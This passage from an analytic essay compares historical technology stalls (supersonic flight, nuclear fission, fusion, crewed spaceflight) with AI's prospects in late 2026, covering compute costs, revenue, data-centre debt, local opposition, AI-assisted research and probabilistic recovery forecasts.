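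The electronics industry solved the battery problem. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries for video cameras in 1991, and buyers of phones and laptops then paid for two decades of improvement. Tesla's first car, in 2008, ran on nearly 7,000 small cells of the kind laptops use. Subsidies, above all in China, helped create a mass market, and by 2024 more than one in five new cars worldwide was electric or a plug-in hybrid. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) reports that battery costs fell by over 90% in a decade.

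The electric car stalled for roughly ninety years and launch costs for forty, so both stalls were lasting by the 25-year definition. Both ended decisively, so they are still useful contrasts, but they are better evidence about which technologies recover than about how quickly. The electric car also shows that a technology with small, cheap units can still stall for a long time if one component limits the whole machine.

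### Eight candidate features

The histories of the four stalls suggest eight possible causes:

| Feature | Present if |
|---|---|
| Physical limit | Nature, or the only known design, makes the performance that people want very expensive |
| Large next step | The smallest useful next step, meaning the cheapest project that would measurably beat the present best, costs more than about $1 billion |
| Few or varied units | Builders make only a few dozen, or change the design nearly every time |
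| No partial revenue | A machine that gets halfway to the goal has no paying customers |
| Substitute | Most buyers can use something cheaper that is good enough |
| One public sponsor | Work stops if a single government stops paying |
| Harm to bystanders | People who don't use the technology bear noise or danger, and may demand a ban |
| Lost skills | The experienced builders and suppliers have gone |

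The next table scores each case during its stall, except solar panels and Chinese reactors, which are scored during their main build-up. A feature fits any of the four original stalls if it is present in that case, and any of the four contrasts if it is absent. "Partly" counts as half a fit.

| Feature | Supersonic flight | US fission | Magnetic fusion | Crewed deep space | Electric cars | Orbital launch | Solar panels | Chinese fission | Fits, out of 8 |
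|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | 5 |
| Large next step | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | 7 |
| Few or varied units | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | 7.5 |
| No partial revenue | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | 6.5 |
| Substitute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 4.5 |
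| One public sponsor | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | 5 |
| Harm to bystanders | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | 5 |
| Lost skills | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | 6.5 |
| Length of stall, years | 46+ | About 35 | 28+ | 53 | About 90 | About 40 | Under 5 | None | – |

Whether a good-enough substitute was available hardly separates lasting stalls from temporary ones, since coal and gas were as available to buyers of solar panels as to buyers of reactors. Dependence on a single public sponsor does little better. It fits Apollo, but dozens of American utilities stopped ordering reactors while the Chinese state kept building them. A single sponsor can abandon a technology, but one with a lasting reason to pay can also protect it from the market.

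Physical limits matter most when they apply to every known design. Wave drag affects anything that flies supersonically through air, whereas the electric car's limit came from lead-acid batteries and no longer applied once cars used other kinds. Lost skills also distinguish lasting stalls from temporary ones well, but mostly because workers leave after a stall begins. The loss of skills helps explain why stalls last, as with American reactors and Moon rockets, but not why they start.

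That leaves the large next step, few or varied units, and the lack of revenue from partial progress. None is enough by itself to make a stall last. American reactors earned money and their construction still stalled, while Chinese reactors are just as large and construction continued. All three features limit how many attempts at improvement anyone can afford.

### Why large, complicated machines improve slowly

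McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, built a simple model of how the number of attempts to improve a machine affects its cost. In the basic version, changing any component affects $d$ components, including itself. At each attempt, an engineer picks a component at random and redesigns the $d$ components it affects. Their new costs are random, and the engineer keeps the changes only if the total cost of those components falls.

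Suppose there is only one component, and new versions are equally likely to cost anything between 0 and 1. The chance that a new version beats the present cost $c$ is then $c$ itself, and a version that succeeds cuts the cost by half on average. The expected gain from an attempt is therefore $c^2/2$. As the cost falls, improvements become both rarer and smaller, so after $t$ attempts the cost is roughly proportional to $1/t$. When a change affects several components, their new versions have to come out well together, which is much less likely. The equations become

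$$\frac{dc}{dt} \approx -K\,c^{\gamma d + 1} \qquad\qquad c(t) \propto t^{-1/(\gamma d)}$$

where $K$ is a constant and $\gamma$ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. In real machines, some components affect more parts than others. McNerney and colleagues therefore replace $d$ with the design complexity $d^*$, which depends on the component that is hardest to improve. If $\gamma$ is 1 and each unit built counts as one attempt, the learning rates are:

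| Design complexity $d^*$ | Learning rate | Total attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times as many |
| 3 | 21% | 8 times as many |
| 5 | 13% | 32 times as many |
| 10 | 7% | 1,024 times as many |

The size of the next step matters because it determines how long an attempt takes. Suppose a technology has a design complexity of 3 and has already had ten attempts. Halving its cost takes 70 more, which is about 16 months at one attempt a week or 70 years at one a year.

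The model also produces stalls. If one component is much harder to improve than the rest, it comes to dominate the total cost. The total then stays flat for long periods and drops suddenly when somebody improves that component. The battery in an electric car is a good example.

The model cannot explain why American reactors became more expensive, because its simulated engineers reject every change that raises the cost. They also search at random and never rearrange the design. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) objects that models of this kind leave out the exchange between science and technology. McNerney and colleagues note that $\gamma$ is difficult to measure. The model is best used to explain why complexity should slow progress, and evidence that complexity does slow progress has to come from elsewhere.

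Some of that evidence comes from *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (2020), a review by Schmidt and his colleague Abhishek Malhotra. It classifies technologies by design complexity and by how far builders must adapt each unit to its site. According to a summary by IIT Delhi, Malhotra's university, they compared 12 low-carbon technologies. Solar panels are simple and look the same everywhere, wind turbines and cars are intermediate, and nuclear plants are both complex and customised. Schmidt told Roberts that he judges complexity by whether replacing one part forces changes in many others. A phone works with a larger battery of the same voltage, but a wind turbine with longer blades may fall apart.

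An improvement to a large plant also has to wait for the next plant, which may be years away or built in another country by engineers who never hear of the improvement. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, describes a related problem: experience with one design does little to reduce the cost of a substantially different one. This helps explain why American utilities learned so little from more than a hundred reactors.

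However, Schmidt said that unpublished work with Malhotra and a third researcher suggested that fast learning also needs a fairly complex manufacturing process, because each step can be improved. A solar panel takes hundreds of steps to make, while a stone axe is so simple to make that even a robot could hardly make it much cheaper.

This classification is less reliable because researchers placed technologies in it by judgement, already knowing which had become cheaper. The review itself calls for more systematic and replicable measurements.

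Unit size is easier to measure. In *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020) compared energy technologies ranging from small household devices to power stations. Technologies with smaller units had higher learning rates, and unit size accounted for about a third of the variation in those rates. The link remained when they counted units built instead of total capacity, which removes the savings from making each unit bigger. Technologies with cheaper units also spread faster, but unit cost accounted for only 22% of the variation in how fast they spread.

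Size and complexity are hard to separate, because expensive machines tend to have more parts. Among technologies people use directly, such as cars and appliances, unit cost accounted for 77% of the variation in the number of components. Nuclear power was an outlier, with a learning rate far lower than its size would suggest. Cars were also an outlier, because they are fairly small but took decades to spread, as they needed roads and changes in how people lived. Small unit size therefore makes fast learning and adoption more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

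Flyvbjerg and colleagues studied cost overruns on 11,011 projects. The average overrun was 1% for solar farms, 12% for wind farms, 60% for aerospace and 120% for nuclear plants. Projects built from repeated standard modules had an average overrun of 12%, compared with 54% for all the others. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the modular group consists of the four project types with the lowest overruns and the researchers sorted the types after ranking them, which made a large difference almost certain. About half of the other projects were in information technology, and excluding those lowers the 54% average to about 33%. The figures for individual project types are more useful, although the solar figure comes from only 41 projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also caution against fully accepting a theory on the basis of one dataset.

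### When people choose to stop

Some stalls happen because people decide that a technology is too dangerous or wrong. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises three case studies, on nuclear power, geoengineering (here, releasing particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the Earth) and human challenge trials (deliberately infecting volunteers to test a vaccine).

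In each case the potential benefits were very large. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much, and that challenge trials might have made covid vaccines available more than a month sooner. Its explanation is that strong social norms, especially when backed by regulation, can outweigh such incentives. Regulators also get blamed when something they approve goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well.

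Restraint can reinforce itself. Opponents of geoengineering experiments argue that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, but their opposition prevents the experiments that could show it. Restraint can also end quickly, because the technology doesn't have to become cheaper first. After the editor of a climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers about it rose more than twentyfold in two years.

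AI Impacts says the main reason to doubt these examples is that it is unclear who gave anything up. A company that financed geoengineering could not charge the world for a cooler climate, so declining may have been ordinary self-interest. The financial benefits are also uncertain. AI Impacts calculates in its nuclear study, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), that replacing coal with nuclear power for a fifth of American electricity could save $16 billion a year, assuming looser regulation would make nuclear power $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal. If the reactors replaced gas instead, the financial saving would be close to zero, though the health and climate benefits would remain.

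Germany is a clearer example. AI Impacts quotes an estimate that closing half of its reactors added $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage and caused 1,100 more deaths a year from air pollution. The estimated benefits were $0.2 billion. A government that accepts such losses is not simply abandoning an uneconomic technology. Whether the decision was wise depends partly on how much weight voters give to the risk of rare disasters.

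Nobody knows how common deliberate restraint is. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists eleven other plausible cases that its researchers have not investigated, including airships and the genetic engineering of humans. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected about 160 candidates and says many need much more analysis. His 2022 Verfassungsblog essay, *Paths Untaken*, argues that people at the time thought many such technologies were inevitable.

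Restraint partly explains two of the four original stalls. It kept supersonic aircraft from flying over land at full speed and stopped nuclear construction in countries such as Italy. It doesn't explain the stalls in fusion or crewed deep-space flight, because nobody banned either technology.

### Regulation against cost

A more general argument is that government is to blame for most technological disappointments since the 1970s. Its best-known statement is *Where Is My Flying Car?*, a book by the nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall. He argues that overregulation, groupthink among scientists, badly designed research funding and a cultural fear of energy use held back nuclear power, nanotechnology and flying cars. Bayesian Investor's *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018), a review of the book, emphasises that Hall blames a broad set of problems.

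In *Why you won't be getting a flying car*, a review in Asia Times, the economist Noah Smith (2026) argues that the main obstacles were cost and weak demand. He agrees that the United States overregulated nuclear power. But France embraced nuclear power, and French electricity costs 28 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 18 in the United States. China is willing to build reactors and has kept their costs down, but it still builds far more solar power. Smith argues that flying cars would beat both cars and airliners only on trips of roughly 150 to 500 miles, which most people make too rarely to justify buying one.

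Smith's comparison of electricity prices is weak evidence, because household bills include taxes and grid costs, and the United States has unusually cheap gas. China provides much better evidence, because reactors there should have kept getting cheaper if regulation were the only obstacle, and they have not.

Hall's side has good evidence too, since construction costs rose much more in the United States, where the rules kept changing, than in France. Regulation can also raise costs indirectly, by stopping companies from building and so from learning from experience. What looks like a cost problem decades later may therefore have begun as a regulatory one. AI Impacts believes this happened to nuclear power after 1970.

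On balance, regulation explains much of the difference between countries, but cost better explains why these technologies stalled even in permissive ones. Hall's complaint about research funding has some merit when applied to fusion's slow international partnership, but countries formed that partnership mainly because the machine was so expensive.

### How much eight cases can settle

With eight features and eight cases, some feature could easily fit well by luck. If coin tosses had decided every entry in the table, a given feature would fit at least seven of the eight cases 3.5% of the time, and there would be about a 25% chance that at least one of the eight features did. Two features fit seven or more cases, which would be much less likely to happen by luck if the two were independent. But they are related, because people build few copies of very expensive machines.

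The true odds of a false match are even higher, because the candidate features came from the histories of the same four stalls. Scoring also involves judgement. If the threshold for a large next step were $200 million instead of $1 billion, orbital launch would have that feature too, and its score would fall from 7 to 6.

The list of features may also be incomplete. AI Impacts suggests that price changes can cause plateaus, for example when cheap fuel reduces the incentive to make tractors more efficient.

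A rival reading of the table is that buyers matter more than machines. Airlines did not want Concorde, American utilities no longer needed more reactors, and after 1969 the United States had little reason to go back to the Moon. Governments arguably never wanted fusion enough to pay for the next machine. By contrast, solar panels had German subsidies, electric cars had Chinese ones, SpaceX launched its own satellites, and China needed more electricity. On this reading, the lack of a committed buyer separates lasting stalls from temporary ones in all eight cases, which no feature in the table does.

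The perfect score is partly circular, because the easiest way to judge whether a buyer was committed is to look at whether the technology succeeded. With fusion, for example, demand for electricity was enormous, and governments would probably have paid for an experiment that cost a hundredth as much. Saying that fusion lacked a committed buyer therefore hides the effect of its price.

Solar panels had only a small market before 2001, yet their cost fell about sevenfold in 21 years. China's reactors had committed buyers throughout, but their cost did not keep falling. Continued improvement therefore seems to depend more on small units and frequent attempts than on demand.

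## Checking which of these features AI has

Judged by the eight features, AI in late 2026 looks more like solar panels or orbital launch than like fusion or flights to the Moon. It fully has only one of the features (harm to bystanders) and partly has two more (a large next step and good-enough substitutes). AI also does part of the research that improves it, which none of the four stalled technologies did. But some of these scores depend on people expecting further progress, so a stall would make them worse.

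### What the next step costs

Beating the best AI model gets more expensive each year. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016, and would pass $1 billion by 2027 if that growth continued. A frontier training run is therefore close to the $1 billion threshold for a large next step.

The data centres used for such runs cost far more. Nebius, which rents out computing power, needs about $250 billion for 5 gigawatts of planned capacity, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that draws on the Financial Times, Axios and The New York Times. At that rate, a 1-gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion, about three times as much as a Vogtle reactor that could power it.

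So far the industry has kept paying for more computing power. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing faster in 2023. If the compute for the largest training runs grew at the same pace, it would rise tenfold in two and a half years. Under the 2020 scaling law, that increase alone would lower the loss by 11%.

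Developers can often beat the best model without a larger pretraining run, which counts against calling this a large next step. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A data centre can also train a model one month and serve paying customers the next, so no single model has to repay the data centre's cost, whereas ITER has no such second use. "Partly" seems the fairest score for AI on this feature.

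### Copies, attempts and physical limits

Having few or varied units was the feature that best separated the eight cases, and AI clearly lacks it. Once a developer has trained a model, it can copy the file at almost no cost. Developers also release new models quickly. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had drawn level with Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

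Attempts at the largest scale are rarer. OpenAI's published pretraining record covers 13 models since 2022, about three a year. Each big data centre also needs its own site and grid connection, as a reactor does. But developers can test most ideas on small models first, for thousands of dollars rather than billions. Three full-scale attempts a year at one company is also far more than fusion has had.

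Beating the best AI performance to date is getting more expensive, but matching an older record is getting much cheaper. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI found the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than for any other transformative technology in history. American nuclear reactors, by contrast, got more expensive.

Nobody knows of a physical limit close to AI's present performance. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a great deal of intelligence is physically possible with very little energy. The limit could instead lie in the only design developers know how to scale. This is roughly the view of AI100, a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to assess AI every five years. According to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the panel found in its November report that developers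 are running short of new, high-quality data and that the compute for frontier models costs too much. It expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

If the panel is right, developers will rely more on other inputs, as they did after the false alarm of 2024, and progress need not stop. The panel's prediction of a turn away from scale also fits poorly with figures that OpenAI released twelve days later. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the company's pretraining losses to help establish a common measure of progress. The losses measure how well the models predict code from OpenAI's own codebase that was kept out of their training.

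Two days later, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The paper found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. Under a power law, multiplying compute by the same factor each year lowers the loss by slightly less each time, so steady growth in compute cannot explain the acceleration.

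It may still be a one-off. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around March in similar terms. If this is right, the old pace will return once OpenAI has caught up. It would also mean that one company recovered from a two-year pause in scaling up pretraining, the kind of short pause that the plateau data tend to miss.

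The acceleration is harder to see in tests of what models can do. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indexes show no matching break in trend. To explain this, a METR research note of 5 December hypothesises that models may differ in how well they use several output tokens. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning. How much AI has sped up is therefore uncertain, but neither kind of measure suggests that it is near a limit.

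### Revenue and borrowed money

Customers pay for partial progress in AI. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. That revenue helps pay for the next round of compute. Epoch AI estimates in Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

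AI does not have the feature "no partial revenue". Warren and Gildea estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service, though some of the customers are AI developers that may be paying with investors' money. By contrast, Concorde never came close to covering its development cost, and fusion has no product to sell. AI100's panel is less favourable, writing that "AI is not yet paying its way", but this is compatible with Warren and Gildea's estimate. The panel finds no clear effect on macroeconomic data or on the returns of the companies that use AI, whereas the estimate compares what customers pay with the cost of existing buildings and chips.

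The larger risk comes from data centres that companies have promised but not yet built. Warren and Gildea calculate that to cover the costs of those committed for the next two years, revenue would have to grow 64% a year, or 2.7-fold over the two years. Since revenue is now 143% of costs, this implies that yearly costs would nearly quadruple.

Companies are borrowing much of the money to build them, and in autumn 2026 lenders became more cautious. Parekh gives these examples:

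| Company | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| CoreWeave, which rents out AI data centres | $72 billion in liabilities; yields on one bond above 15% |
| SB Energy, a data-centre developer | $174 billion in capital needs and no data centre completed |
| Nscale, a data-centre developer | About 25,000 advanced chips online in August, nearly 500,000 planned |
| Nebius | Perhaps a fifth of its $250 billion raised |

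Worldwide debt issuance for AI fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. Two months of data are too few to establish a trend, and Parekh himself expects the industry to build more slowly rather than stop. Builders had not slowed down by late summer. Wilkins (2026), in *This Graph of Data Center Spending Compared to All Other Construction*, reports that American data-centre construction grew 64.5% in a year, while almost every other kind of construction shrank.

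But the debts could turn a modest disappointment into a sharp cut. CoreWeave signs leases of 15 years or more and rents the space out for shorter periods, so it has to keep paying if its customers leave. Some companies also depend on just a few customers. OpenAI accounts for most of SB Energy's $430 billion of contracted revenue, and Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85% of Nscale's contracts.

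Unlike Apollo, AI does not depend on one public sponsor. At least three American companies have models near the top of Epoch AI's index, and China has its own developers. If the American companies stopped, the Chinese ones would have commercial and strategic reasons to continue, though with much less equipment. According to Epoch AI's import data, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. But private companies can all stop at once if they rely on the same investors. Dozens of separate American utilities did so in the 1970s.

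Buyers can use slightly older models as a cheaper substitute for the best ones. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, matches the cybersecurity scores of the top closed models from six or seven months earlier. But many buyers currently pay more for the newest model because it can do things the older ones cannot. This feature scores "partly".

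### Opposition and proposals to slow down

AI most resembles supersonic flight and nuclear power in that people who do not use it fear or suffer harm from it. In November 2026 American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Constantin. Parekh, citing the Financial Times, reports that more than 1,000 American communities tried to introduce moratoria or other restrictions that year. In a University of Pennsylvania poll, more than 60% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area. By October, at least 47 large projects had been delayed, withdrawn or refused.

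Parekh also cites an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that only about 35% of the planned American pipeline is credible. Developers often propose more sites than they intend to build on, so many of the other projects may never have been serious, and the low figure doesn't necessarily mean that construction plans are collapsing.

Local opposition is less restrictive than the ban on sonic booms, which covered a whole country. A developer turned away by one county can try another county or country. Parekh argues that moratoria mostly postpone the shortage or move it elsewhere. A national ban in the United States would be far more serious, because most of the world's AI computing power is there.

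The other proposals concern training itself, and they come partly from the developers. Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measures. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached some milestone. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but listed drawbacks of basing them on loss, two of which Lorica explains. Companies would have an incentive to push reinforcement learning harder, and they could use the wait to find better ways to train. Such a limit might therefore slow progress less than it appears to.

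A limit of this kind is meant to be temporary, but the American ban on supersonic flight over land has lasted since 1973 because there is no agreed standard for an acceptable sonic boom. If nobody could agree on how well a developer must understand its models, a limit on training could last just as long. Competition makes a lasting limit less likely, since every major developer would have to comply. These limits are only proposals for now, so AI gets a "yes" for "harm to bystanders" mainly because of the data centres.

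### Skilled people and new ideas

AI is gaining skilled workers. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025 and found 918,862 cases in which an author moved from one branch of computer science to another. Of those moves, 54% were into AI. AI's share of the papers rose from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025.

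Lu and colleagues see a danger in this. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly research attention is spread across keywords. It is 0 if every keyword gets equal attention and approaches 1 if a single keyword gets it all. The coefficient barely changed until 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025. They also counted active ideas, treating each noun that appears regularly in abstracts as an idea. The number rose to a new high after each breakthrough and then fell, and the fall was steeper after the transformer than after AlexNet, the image-recognition model that revived neural networks in 2012.

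The next breakthrough may have to come from ideas that the present approach does not use, and fewer people may be working on those ideas now. Neural networks survived the second AI winter because a minority of researchers kept working on them. If scaling stalled, a narrower field might take longer to find a replacement.

The study is weak evidence about AI's future, though. Popular AI's *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026) notes that a noun is not a scientific idea, since researchers can develop new methods using old words, and that much industrial research is never published. Lu and colleagues call the period since 2022 too short for a definite conclusion. The field also grew over these years, so an unfashionable approach could lose share and still have more people working on it than before. The study is more relevant to how long a stall might last than to whether one is coming. It does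 not change the score of "no" for lost skills.

### AI that works on AI

An airliner cannot help to design a faster airliner, but AI models now write code and run experiments for the people who build their successors. The most detailed evidence on how much this helps comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

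| Question | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| How fast Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |
| The same, from Anthropic's version of the capabilities index | 1.9 times |
| Range under other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
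| Share of the current speed-up due to AI | Perhaps 80% |

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further speed-up over the next year. Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. It adds that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included, because the released models alone could fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress.

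A doubling of overall progress would mean that researchers themselves work much more than twice as fast, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If compute contributes $c$ a year and methods contribute $a$, doubling the total without faster growth in compute requires methods to improve

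$$\frac{2(c+a)-c}{a} = 2 + \frac{c}{a}$$

times as fast. That is 3 times if the two contribute equally and 2.5 times if methods contribute twice as much. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of researchers' output, so going three times as fast takes nine times the output. After allowing for uncertainty, Cotra arrives at 4 to 9 times, and then at about 10, because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner.

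Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, separately calculated a lower bound. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24, and he thinks this means researchers' output more than doubled. Some of his colleagues disagree.

METR's estimate of AI's share may be too high. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have bought more compute for experiments as its researchers got faster. He uses a model in which

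$$\text{progress in methods} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{experiment compute}^{0.45}$$

In that model, a 2.5-fold speed-up takes 5.3 times the labour if experiment compute stays the same, but only 3 times if experiment compute doubles. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. For the risk of a stall, the dependence on compute matters more than AI's exact share. If research depends on experiments, and experiments depend on chips, a shortage of money would also slow the research that AI speeds up.

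AI is still poor at inventing methods on its own. In October, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) described a test in which Epoch AI asked recent models to find a new training technique. Epoch AI compared the results with a published human method that the models had never seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. The best attempt used thousands of dollars of computing time and achieved 15% of that method's gain. The test used only one method for comparison, but METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. Anthropic's researchers, however, described early signs that it soon might.

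The writer Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, gives the main sceptical argument about where this leads. He accepts that AI helps to improve itself, but estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to keep itself going. In a simple version of the argument, each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement $r$ times as large. The total is then

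$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

as long as $r$ is below 1. If $r$ is 1 or more, progress sustains itself. Naam's estimate would put $r$ between 0.1 and 0.2, so that self-improvement adds only 11–25% to whatever people achieve by other means.

METR's findings suggest that the feedback is stronger than Naam thought when he wrote in September. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then 0.8 of every 2 units of progress comes from AI, and the same crude arithmetic gives an $r$ of 0.4. That is still well short of 1, but it could rise as models improve. Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound quickly, and Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The evidence supports the view that AI's help makes a stall less likely to begin in the next year or two, but it is much weaker evidence that this help would end a stall.

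### How the scores would change in a stall

Customers pay for what models can do today, but lenders and shareholders are also paying for what they expect models to do later. If progress stopped, the first group would mostly stay and many in the second would leave. Warren and Gildea's figures show how quickly that could hurt. If revenue grows by a fraction $g$ a year, the share of committed data-centre costs that it covers after two years is

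$$\left(\frac{1+g}{1.64}\right)^2$$

Revenue would cover 63% of the cost if it grew 30% a year, and 37% if it didn't grow. Companies could reduce the gap by canceling some of the chips they have ordered, but that would also postpone the next step in scaling.

In an AI bust, bankrupt data-centre companies would sell their equipment cheaply, and researchers with unusual ideas could afford far larger experiments than they can now. A bust in fusion would not help researchers in this way, because nobody could buy a reactor like ITER second-hand.

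A stall would also remove much of the advantage of having the newest model. If open-weight developers kept going, they could catch up within a year or so, and prices would fall towards the cost of running the models. The leading companies would then have less revenue to pay for another attempt. AI would still help with research, but that help would stop growing because the models would have stopped improving. By Cotra's reasoning, it has to keep growing just to maintain today's pace.

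| Feature | Late 2026 | A few years into a stall | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | No | Partly | The only design known to scale would have stopped delivering or become unaffordable |
| Large next step | Partly | Yes | Developers would already have tried the cheaper ways forward |
| Few or varied units | No | No | Copying and small experiments would stay cheap |
| No partial revenue | No | No | Existing models would keep most of their customers |
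| Substitute | Partly | Yes | Open-weight models would catch up |
| One public sponsor | No | No | Several companies and countries would still have reasons to try |
| Harm to bystanders | Yes | Yes | Existing data centres would still need land, water and power |
| Lost skills | No | Partly | Some specialists would leave, though products would still employ many |

The next table uses these scores to make a rough comparison between AI and the eight earlier cases. It counts the features on which AI differs from each case, with a difference counting as half a point when only one of the two scores is "partly". A lower number means a closer match.

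| Case | Difference from AI, late 2026 | Difference from AI in a stall |
|---|---|---|
| Orbital launch | 2 | 4 |
| Solar panels | 2 | 3 |
| Chinese fission | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| US fission | 3 | 2 |
| Electric cars | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Supersonic flight | 5 | 3 |
| Magnetic fusion | 5 | 4 |
| Crewed deep space | 6 | 5 |

Today AI most closely resembles two technologies that became cheap. In a stall it would most closely resemble American nuclear power, whose reactors kept earning money for decades while almost nobody ordered new ones. The second-closest match is only half a point behind, so changing one score could reverse the order. Counting every feature equally is also a simplification. The most important remaining difference from American reactors is that AI developers could still make many cheap attempts at improvement.

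## Turning the comparison into a forecast, and how such forecasts have fared

A government deciding whether to keep its AI testing institute open during a stall would need a probability, which a resemblance to American reactors doesn't provide. If a scaling stall had just begun, how likely would AI progress be to resume within ten years, through scaling or some other method?

### A worked forecast

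By the usual dating, the AI winters lasted about 6.5 years each, and the technology plateaus ended at a rate of about 3.7% a year. If stalls end at a constant yearly rate $h$, the chance that one ends within $t$ years is $1 - e^{-ht}$. For the winters, $h$ is 1/6.5, or about 15%, which gives a 79% chance of recovery within ten years. The plateau rate gives 31%. An analyst with no reason to prefer either class would weight them equally and get 55%. The chance that a stall lasts at least 25 years is 2% at the winter rate, 39% at the plateau rate and 21% with equal weights.

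These weights should change as the stall goes on. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the weight on the winters after $t$ years without recovery. If the starting weight is $w$, it becomes

$$w_t = \frac{w\,e^{-t/6.5}}{w\,e^{-t/6.5} + (1-w)\,e^{-0.037t}}$$

| Years without recovery | Weight on the winters | Chance of recovery in the next ten years | Chance that the stall reaches 25 years |
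|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 55% | 21% |
| 5 | 36% | 48% | 32% |
| 10 | 24% | 42% | 46% |
| 20 | 9% | 35% | 80% |

In this model, the outlook worsens with each year without recovery because the stall is more likely to be the kind that is slower to end, even though neither kind gets harder to end with age.

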